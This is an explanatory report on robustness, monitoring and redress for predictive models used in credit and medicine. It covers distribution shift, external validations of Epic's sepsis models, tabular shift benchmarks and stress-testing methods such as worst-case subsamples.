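# Robustness, monitoring and redress in the responsible deployment of predictive models

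## What does a predictive model need besides explanation and fairness?

A predictive model is a system that uses a record of past cases to estimate an unknown fact about a new one, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient has a disease or whether a benefit claim is fraudulent. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use such models to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Two well-known demands on these models are that people can get an explanation of the output and that the model does not treat one group worse than another. A model can meet both demands and still lose accuracy when conditions change, and a person wrongly assessed may find no way to get the decision corrected. A model therefore also needs stress tests before it goes into use, monitoring while it is in use, and redress for the people whose cases it gets wrong.

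### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. The lender takes her income and the amount she wants from the application form, and buys her credit report, a credit bureau's record of her debts and payments. The lender uses these to fill in a fixed list of inputs, which can be short. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) uses ten inputs per loan, including income, the ratio of debt to income, length of employment, home ownership and zip code. The model combines the inputs into a score, in this case an estimated 12% probability that she will default.

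The lender also has to choose thresholds for turning a score into a decision. This lender refuses anyone above 10%, approves anyone below 8%, and passes the cases in between to a loan officer. (US regulators call that middle zone a "gray band.") At 12%, the woman is refused without an officer looking at her file. If the lender had set its upper limit at 13%, the same score would have sent her file to an officer.

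Real lenders add more steps. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank, interviewed for *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), said the bank's final score combined a credit-bureau score (85%) with an internal score (15%), and that the bank then separately checked what the customer could afford. The bank had added inputs because customers could raise their own limits by using their accounts more often.

Three parties are involved in the woman's refusal. The developer, often an outside firm, built the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, here the lender, which chose the threshold and is responsible for the decision. The affected person is the applicant. The deployer may know little about the model it bought. The April 2025 rules on federal agencies' use of AI, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), address this by requiring an agency that cannot access a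 vendor's code, model or data to test by sending queries and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

### Explained, fair and wrong

An explanation of a prediction describes which inputs raised or lowered the model's output in that case. Group fairness is the statistical condition that some rate, such as the approval rate or the error rate, is equal across groups such as men and women.

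US law requires only a fairly limited explanation when a lender refuses credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons, which must match the factors it actually scored. One accepted method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and to report the factors with the largest shortfall. The lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without describing how or why it counted against the applicant.

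Suppose the lender checks its model on last year's 2,000 applicants, half of them men and half women. The model approved 700 of each. Of those approved, 35 men and 35 women defaulted, a rate of 5% for both groups. Every refusal included an accurate list of reasons. The model therefore passes the checks for both explanation and fairness.

The next year, car prices and interest rates rise, which raises monthly payments. The lender again approves 700 men and 700 women, but this time 56 of each default, or 8%. Approval and default rates still match between men and women, and the reasons still describe the calculation correctly. But the model now understates the risk of the people it approves, and 42 more borrowers than the year before have taken on a loan they could not repay.

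The woman was refused because of a different sort of error, a large debt on her credit report that belongs to somebody else. The model puts her at 12%, but without that debt she would be at 6% and would have the loan. The lender's notice correctly lists "total debt" as the reason for the refusal, and one mistaken refusal among 2,000 applications barely changes a group rate.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. In a 2013 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 consumers went through 2,968 of their own credit reports with a helper and disputed what looked wrong. One in five had an error that a bureau then corrected. About one in 20 saw a score change by more than 25 points, and one in 250 by more than 100. The figures are old, but the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, was still relying on them in June 2026. NCLC (2026) lists debts from identity theft, files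 that mix up two people, and living consumers marked as dead. ProPublica (2026) reported the case of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose score fell by roughly 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. The loan's account manager confirmed that Sheppard did not owe it. Four rounds of disputes failed to remove it, and Sheppard sued in January 2026.

### How conditions change

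Statisticians have a precise way to describe the lender's bad second year. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution in the data behind the model and the one it meets in use:

P_training(X,Y) ≠ P_use(X,Y)

The joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y can be written as P(X) × P(Y|X) or as P(Y) × P(X|Y), where P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs. The standard types of distribution shift differ in which of these factors changes.

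In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the lender launches a phone app and gets applications from many more people in their twenties with short credit histories. A person with a given record is as likely to repay as before, but more of the records are of a kind that was rare in the training data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to classify cartoons of them. Covariate shift does harm because models are least accurate on the kinds of input that were rare in their training data. It would not affect the accuracy of any estimate if the model were right for every possible input.

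**Label shift** occurs when the outcome becomes more or less common, changing P(Y), while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes rarer after an epidemic, but the people who have it show the same symptoms as before.

**The link between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), changes.** This is concept shift, and a version of it affected American credit scores during the Covid-19 pandemic. Relief payments and pauses on loan repayment pushed scores up, and many borrowers left the "subprime" band below 620. Those who remained were on average worse risks. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, found that the share of subprime car-loan debt at least 30 days overdue rose from 12% at the end of 2019 to 15% in late 2023. When they kept every borrower at their 2019 score, the late-2023 figure was about 10%. A score under 620 had therefore come to indicate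 a higher risk of late payment than it did before the pandemic.

Some higher scores also came to carry more risk than they had before. TransUnion's *More Consumers Migrating to Higher Credit Scores Since Beginning of Pandemic* compared new personal-loan borrowers in 2021 whose scores had recently risen with borrowers from before the pandemic. The 2021 borrowers fell behind on payments at about the same rate as earlier borrowers with scores 25 points lower. For car loans the gap was 10 points. A lender using a 2018 table to estimate risk from 2021 scores would have underestimated the risk of these borrowers, and a table corrected for 2021 would soon have become inaccurate too. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rise in scores is gradually reversing, while recent car loans still go bad more often than pre-pandemic ones.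 This is partly because higher car prices and interest rates, which are not part of the scores, raised monthly payments by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023.

The three forms of shift overlap. If a disease becomes rarer and its symptoms stay the same, the probability of disease given the symptoms falls too, so label shift also changes P(Y|X). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates which distributions change under each form. The forms are easier to tell apart by what stays fixed: P(Y|X) under covariate shift, P(X|Y) under label shift, and neither under concept shift. Real changes may not fit any one form, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism that assuming covariate shift or label shift alone is too narrow for common tasks. But it also points out that meaningful prediction on the new data is not feasible without some assumption about the shift,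 so a deployer has to commit to some view of what has changed.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a way to diagnose credit models that have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad. The lender first checks whether a changed mix of applicants explains the drop, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes only the rest to the model itself.

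### Measuring performance

Whether a shift has hurt a model depends on the performance measure. Here, a "positive" case has the outcome in question, such as a disease or a default, and the model "flags" any case that scores above the threshold.

- Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are in fact positive.
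- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.
- Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so that of cases scored 20% about one in five has the outcome.

A disease test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% might be used on two groups of 1,000 people, one in which 10% have the disease and one in which 2% do.

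| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged (80%) | 80 | 16 |
| People without the disease | 900 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged (10%) | 90 | 98 |
| All flagged | 170 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

In the first population a flag is right nearly half the time. In the second it is wrong six times out of seven, although nobody has touched the model. The general formula is

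positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. Sensitivity and specificity did not move because each uses only one kind of case. As *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains, changing only the ratio of positive to negative cases leaves both of them, and so the AUC, as they were. A hospital that tracked only those three numbers would see nothing wrong. Calibration does break. If the model was well calibrated at 10% prevalence, a patient it scores at 20% has only about a 4% chance of disease once prevalence has dropped to 2%.

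A model can still rank borrowers correctly after its probabilities have become inaccurate. TransUnion, which sells credit scores, defends them in roughly this way, saying that they still put borrowers in the right order of risk even if some do worse than their score would once have implied. Ranking can also decay. Rahman and Tabassum used 1.35 million loans to compare a model fixed on loans issued before 2010 with one refitted every year on the previous three years' loans. Over 2010 to 2018, the fixed model averaged an AUC of 0.61 and the refitted one 0.66. The gap may not be typical, because this is one dataset and the fixed model was trained on loans made around the financial crisis. Rahman and Tabassum also tried a simpler repair, keeping the old model and re-mapping its scores to probabilities each year using the previous year's defaults. This reduced the average calibration error from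 0.035 to 0.026 but left the AUC at 0.61.

The same arithmetic complicates the fairness test. One common standard, equalized odds, requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in every group. If 10% of one group and 2% of another have the disease, the test in the table meets this standard, but a flag is right 47% of the time in the first group and 14% in the second. A model that meets the standard may also stop meeting it when the data change. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) shows that the equalized-odds gap will carry over to new data if the inputs are distributed as before among people of the same group with the same outcome. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derive limits on how unfair a once-fair model can become, but only for shifts of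 limited size.

### Before, during and after

A stress test happens before deployment. Developers normally check a model on held-out data, past cases that they kept back when fitting it, which usually come from the same source as the rest. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, argue that such a check guarantees nothing about behaviour in practice, and that a system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults in the remaining 1%. They want machine learning to borrow from software engineering, where testers put a program under difficult conditions. The car lender would test, before making the first loan, how the model performs if monthly payments jump or if the applicants are much younger. A stress test covers only the conditions that somebody thinks of, and few lenders in 2019 would have thought of a pandemic in which credit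 scores went up.

Monitoring is meant to catch changes that nobody anticipated. The deployer checks the model repeatedly while it is in use and gets an alert when its data or results move too far from a set standard. The true outcome is the best signal, but Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* that outcomes in live use are seldom available in time, so deployers monitor the inputs and predictions instead. A borrower may take years to default on a car loan, and the lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In some settings, the prediction also changes the outcome it is meant to predict, an effect known as performativity.

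Neither safeguard would have helped the woman, because the error was in her record alone and the model may still work well on average. Redress acts after the decision, one case at a time, and covers the ways she can have the refusal reviewed, corrected or compensated. Contesting the refusal as wrong is different from recourse, which means accepting it and changing her circumstances to get a better answer next time. Recourse such as paying down a debt does not help someone who does not owe it.

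US federal agencies already have to provide robustness, monitoring and redress. For "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions on access to credit, housing or employment, OMB's 2025 memorandum requires testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring that can detect changes in context or data, and timely human review with a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies can waive individual requirements, and the memorandum does not bind a private car lender. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the memorandum and its Biden-era predecessor to a decade of advocacy that led to the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or switch the systems off. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that a handful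 of departments were still working to comply after the deadline.

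## How much accuracy do models lose outside the data they were built on?

Researchers have measured losses ranging from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points of accuracy, and the same model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. In medicine, most of these figures come from external validation, which means testing a finished model on cases from a place or period that the developer did not use to build it. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Its developer, Epic Systems, sells medical-record software that covers about half of US patients, and hundreds of hospitals use the model as part of that software.

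### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs such as laboratory results and medications and converts the sum into a risk score. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

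In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model alerted on 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), and 12% of those involved sepsis (the positive predictive value). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the 843 patients it caught, only 183 did not receive antibiotics in time, so the alerts could add little for most of them.

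Part of the drop in AUC from 0.83, the top of Epic's range, to 0.63 came from changes in how sepsis was defined and timed rather than from distribution shift. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about definition and timing. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) notes that another team later tested the same model with a definition based on billing codes and got an AUC of 0.83.

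The timing of the predictions alone can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a second test, on 77,000 adults. The AUC was 0.87 when the test included every score from the hospital stay, 0.62 when it included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than chance, when it included only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect the doctor's own suspicion, since patients get cultures and antibiotics once somebody thinks they may have sepsis. If so, the model was most accurate when staff already suspected sepsis and its predictions were least needed.

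The choice of time window has a similar effect on the positive predictive value. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits in Houston during 2023, of which 7,183 triggered an alert. The positive predictive value was 7.6% when only sepsis within six hours after the alert counted, and 31.4% when sepsis at any time during the hospital stay counted. But half of the patients counted under the longer window already had sepsis when the alert appeared, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

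### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Hospitals can refit it on their own patients' records. Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 research definition, which requires both a suspected infection (a culture order plus antibiotics) and a marked worsening of organ function.

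The largest test of Epic's sepsis model so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. The study recorded scores from both versions of the model in real time, while staff saw alerts only from version 2, which all four systems had refitted on local data. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients, and did better at every site and every threshold. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, so this time the model performed about as well as its developer had said.

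To compare sites, Wong and colleagues set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

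The thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The AUC is also a poor guide to how far staff can trust an alert. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had the best AUC, but a patient who triggered an alert in Oregon was more likely to have sepsis than one who did so at MetroHealth, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon.

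Wong and colleagues offer some reasons for the variation. Version 2 seems better at detecting sepsis that starts outside hospital than sepsis that develops in hospital, and it did worse at the two sites that were only a large referral centre, where patients are sicker and stay longer. The developer also advises ignoring any score from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. The study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients are treated as missed cases, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

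The alert burden is heavy everywhere. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours, or 24 to 69 to find one who develops it within four hours. A hospital can reduce the total by silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Because the model was already in use during the study, its alerts may have influenced which patients were recorded as having sepsis. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. They also checked version 2's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond what the groups' sepsis rates would predict, even though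 the hospitals' correct thresholds ranged from 14 to 37.

### What counts as sepsis, and what counts as a prediction

Dutta and colleagues tested the same model on the same patients under three definitions of sepsis. They ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in New England, without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to grade hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.85 under the definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. There were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 and 2,366 under the Medicare definition, which helps explain why the positive predictive value was higher under Sepsis-3 (11%) than under the Medicare definition (7%), even though the AUC was lower.

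The choice of patients matters at least as much. In that study, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Most of those patients clearly did not have sepsis, and ranking them below the sick ones raises a model's AUC. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75. Doctors are more likely to be unsure about these patients, and a hospital that expects an AUC of 0.89 on its wards will get a lower figure.

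Version 2 is clearly better than version 1 in one respect. Its AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. It fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactic acid test, another sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they kept only scores from before the earliest of all three orders.

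Measured accuracy also depends on whether studies score patients or individual predictions. A patient who stays for a week gets hundreds of predictions. Most studies use only one per patient, usually the highest, and check whether it crossed the threshold before sepsis began. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored version 2 both ways on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. When they scored by patient, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they scored by prediction, checking at each hour whether sepsis followed in the next eight, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

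Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alarms from earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis stay a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so they have little time to set off a false alarm. When the researchers simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, the prediction-level AUC fell to 0.53, apparently because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one.

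The 0.62 is well below the other two teams' prediction-level results, which ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four to twelve hours. The Boston hospitals used the version not refitted on local patients, which probably explains some of the difference. The method may explain more, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them. Sepsis and high scores both tend to begin early in the stay, so when all the hours are pooled, a model can get a higher AUC by scoring new arrivals higher, even if it can't tell which of them are getting worse.

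The right way of scoring depends on how the predictions are used. A nurse deciding whether to act on an alert now on the screen needs the prediction-level figure. The patient-level figure is closer to what a hospital needs if it uses the scores to put patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay.

### Epic's figures and outside figures

Epic's software also predicts outcomes other than sepsis. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) gathered 22 outside studies with more than 2.3 million patients and compared the average AUC for each tool with Epic's own figure.

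| What the tool predicts | Outside studies | AUC in outside studies | AUC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Death within a set period (End-of-Life Care Index) | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Death in intensive care | 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

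Epic's figure is higher in every row, but in half of the rows the difference is 0.03 or less. Some of the larger gaps have explanations other than a model losing accuracy on new data. Two of the three studies of the End-of-Life Care Index tested it only on cancer patients, whose risks are more alike and so harder to rank, and got 0.71 and 0.73. The third tested it on more than 200,000 people aged 65 and over and got 0.82. For sepsis, Patel and colleagues used the 0.62 from the second Michigan test, although the same test gave 0.87 when all scores were included.

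Results also varied widely around the averages. For each tool, at least 93% of the variation reflected real differences between sites and studies rather than chance. In one network of nine hospitals, the AUC of the first sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, where about 12% of patients had it.

The table may not show the loss to expect from a typical deployed model, because the studies are not a random sample. A validation needs a hospital with researchers, time and access to the scores, and at least five of the 22 studies used patients from the University of Michigan. Patel and colleagues point out that teams with disappointing results may not publish them, which would make the average accuracy too high. It could also be too low, if researchers prefer to test products they already distrust. Hospitals commonly adopt such tools without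 testing them locally, and nobody knows how well the models work in those hospitals.

A low AUC also does not prove that a tool is useless. The team that reported an AUC of 0.83 for the first sepsis model also reported that the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after their hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta and colleagues are sceptical of this result because the study compared the periods before and after the alerts were introduced and used billing codes to identify cases. Staff who look harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no lives are saved.

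### Income, credit and benefits

For income, credit and public benefits, the best evidence comes from models that researchers built on public data. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 prediction tasks from tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as survey answers or loan files). For each task, they trained models on some groups of people, then compared accuracy on new cases from those groups with accuracy on a group left out of training. The table gives the results for the best standard model on seven of the tasks.

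| Prediction | What set the left-out group apart | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $56,000 or more | Region | −1.3 |
| Unemployment | Education | −1.3 |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | −2.4 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity credit line | Outside estimate of risk | −22.6 |
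| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 |

An income model lost very little accuracy when it was moved to another part of the country, while a credit model lost almost 25 percentage points when it was applied to borrowers at a different level of risk. But Gardner and colleagues only included a task in the collection if good models showed a statistically significant accuracy gap on it. The table therefore shows how large losses can get, but not how often a model moves to a new group without losing accuracy.

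The size of the loss was correlated with the change in how common the outcome was (about 0.7). Some of this follows from how accuracy is calculated. A model that answers "no" for everybody is 90% accurate where one person in ten has the outcome and 60% accurate where four in ten do. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply when the outcome becomes more common, even if the model ranks people as well as before.

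In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, also known as WhyShift, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets. They found that concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), was the main form of shift in about 80% of 169 pairs of training and target populations.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) attributes the concept shift common in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both the inputs and the outcome. For example, a form might record a worker's occupation, schooling and hours but not local wages, so the same entries go with a higher income in one state than in another. Similarly, the credit scores of car-loan borrowers after the pandemic took no account of car prices or interest rates. A photograph of a cat, by contrast, contains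 everything needed to label it, so people in different places will give it the same label.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in how common the outcome is, even if other things change too. If receiving food stamps becomes more common among people with the same recorded characteristics, P(Y|X) has also changed, which Liu and colleagues would call concept shift. Gardner and colleagues found no clear direct link between concept shift and the loss of accuracy, but they describe that analysis as exploratory. On balance, concept shift is more likely to be the main cause for income and benefits data, though five datasets is a small sample.

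Studies disagree about whether a deployer can pick a model by its ordinary test result. Gardner and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on familiar groups also tended to have higher accuracy on the left-out group, which would support doing so. In the WhyShift data, this held only where covariate shift dominated. Gardner and colleagues also pooled all 15 tasks, and any model will score well on both familiar and left-out groups if the task is easy, so their correlation may be less useful for choosing between models for a single task. A deployer who suspects concept shift needs some true outcomes from the new population, because the old data and the new inputs can't show how the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed.

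### Decay over time

A model can also lose accuracy over time, even when it is used in the same setting. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts TableShift, which tests models on different groups of people from those they were trained on, with TabReD, a newer benchmark for shifts over time. Rubachev and colleagues, who built TabReD, argue that all tabular data belongs to some period, and that researchers should train on earlier records and test on later ones, especially for industrial uses. A random split mixes earlier and later records, which can completely hide the loss of accuracy over time.

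Most external validations cannot separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of using it in a new place. Epic built its first sepsis model on records from 2013 to 2015, and the Michigan team tested it in another hospital on patients from 2018 and 2019, so both the period and the hospital had changed. Rahman and Tabassum's loan study is more informative about the effect of age because it followed one set of loans year by year. In that study, a fixed model did worse than one that was regularly refitted.

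A model's accuracy does not always decline, at least over short periods. Dutta and colleagues calculated the second sepsis model's AUC for each week from March 17 to August 31, 2024, without changing the model, and detected no drift. They had trained it on patients from January to May 2023, so the training data were at least ten months old when the test began. Its overall AUC of 0.89 was slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported. But the test did not include a full winter, when respiratory infections are most common, and calibration can change even when AUC is stable.

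A sudden change in the patients does not always make a model worse at ranking them by risk. Patel and colleagues include a Michigan study of a tool that predicts deterioration on the ward. Its AUC was 0.80 both in Covid-19 patients, a fifth of whom deteriorated, and in other patients, 4% of whom did. In another study, of 500 Covid-19 patients, the same tool's AUC was only 0.63.

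## How can a model be stress-tested before it is used?

A deployer can test the model on cases that differ in a known way from its training data, or search existing test data for the kinds of cases where it does worst. Both methods need only the model's predictions and some cases with known outcomes, so a bank or hospital can test a product without seeing its code. They reveal weaknesses that an ordinary test score hides, but only under conditions found in the test data. Developers can also train a model to withstand shifts in the data, which has helped with some kinds of shift but not others.

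### Testing on data with a known change

The most direct test is external validation, which uses data from a site or later period that the developer kept out of training. Developers can also score the model separately for specific subgroups, such as women or people over 65, but it is hard to know which subgroups to choose. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, examined a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. They found marked differences in error between groups defined by both age and race, which splitting by age or race alone concealed. But testing every combination soon leaves too few cases in each subgroup. Five age bands, four racial groups and two sexes make 40 subgroups, so a lender's test set of 2,000 borrowers has an average of 50 in each. At a default rate of 5%, only two or three of them default.

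Another approach is to damage the inputs on purpose and leave the outcomes unchanged. A lender might blank out the length of employment in a fifth of its test applications, or enter monthly income where the form asks for annual income, and count how many decisions change. Some kinds of damage can reduce accuracy much more than others. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested 50 copies of a standard image classifier. The copies were right 76% of the time on clean photographs, 61% when the brightness was badly off, and 20% when the photographs were heavily pixelated.

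A tester can also change one detail in a case and check that the output stays the same when it should. D'Amour and colleagues altered the recorded time of day in hospital data to see how much a model for predicting kidney injury relied on ward routines. Most patients have the relevant blood test in the morning, while those who need closer watching have extra tests at other times. A model could learn from the timing of a test instead of its result, and would then do badly in a hospital with a different routine.

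### The worst-case subsample

All of these tests cover a change that somebody thought of in advance. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, devised a method that needs less foresight. The tester decides only what might change and how large the change might be, and then calculates which change of that kind would do the most harm. The steps are:

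1. Choose the variables that may change, W, and the variables whose distribution must stay as it is, Z. To study a change in medical practice, W might be whether the doctor ordered a blood test, and Z the patient's age.
2. Choose a proportion p of the test data, such as half. A smaller proportion allows a more extreme change.
3. Find the worst-case subsample. This is the part of the data, of size p, on which the model has the highest average loss. The tester may select cases only by their values of W and Z, and the mix of Z must match the full data.
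4. Estimate the average loss in that subsample, with a margin of error.

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so its average is the error rate.

Suppose a hospital's patients fall into four groups of equal size.

| Group | Average loss | In the worst half if anything may change | In the worst half if the age mix is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
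| Young, tested | 0.05 | | |
| Young, untested | 0.10 | | yes |
| Old, tested | 0.20 | yes | |
| Old, untested | 0.40 | yes | yes |
| **Average** | **0.1875** | **0.30** | **0.25** |

If anything may change, the worst half consists of all the old patients, and the average loss is (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = 0.30. If the age mix is fixed, half of the subsample must be young, so the worst half consists of the untested patients in both age groups, and the average loss is (0.10 + 0.40)/2 = 0.25. For a hospital that expects the same patients but less testing, 0.25 is the relevant figure, because 0.30 is the loss when everyone is old.

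In general, the worst-case loss is

R(p) = maximum over h of (1/p) × E[h(W,Z) × μ(W,Z)], subject to E[h(W,Z) | Z] = p

E is an average over the test data, and μ(W,Z) is the expected loss for cases with given values of W and Z. The function h(W,Z) is the fraction of those cases that go into the subsample. The condition on the right requires the subsample to include the same fraction p of every age group, which keeps the age mix fixed.

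The 0.25 predicts the effect of less testing only if today's untested patients resemble those who would newly go untested. If doctors tested the patients who looked sickest, and the data do not record how sick patients looked, today's untested patients are healthier than those a new policy would leave untested. Z therefore has to include the information doctors use to decide whether to order the test.

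The choice of variables also determines whether the test covers concept shift, the change in P(Y|X) that Liu and colleagues found to be common in tabular data. If only inputs may change, the calculation assumes that people with given inputs will behave as before. A lender can drop that assumption by fixing the application data and letting the outcome change. Suppose 5% of its borrowers default. At a proportion of 62.5%, the worst-case subsample keeps every defaulter and leaves out enough of the others to raise the default rate to 5/62.5 = 8%. The rate is multiplied by 1.6 for every type of applicant. The car lender saw the same overall rise in its second year. It could not have known in advance that 62.5% was the right proportion, but it could have tried several to see how quickly its risk estimates went wrong.

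### Why the obvious estimate is biased

The average losses of the four groups above were known. Real data give only one outcome per person, so the tester can see whether the model was right about each patient but cannot observe μ, the expected loss for patients of that kind. With many inputs, hardly any two patients are alike, so there is no group of similar patients to average over.

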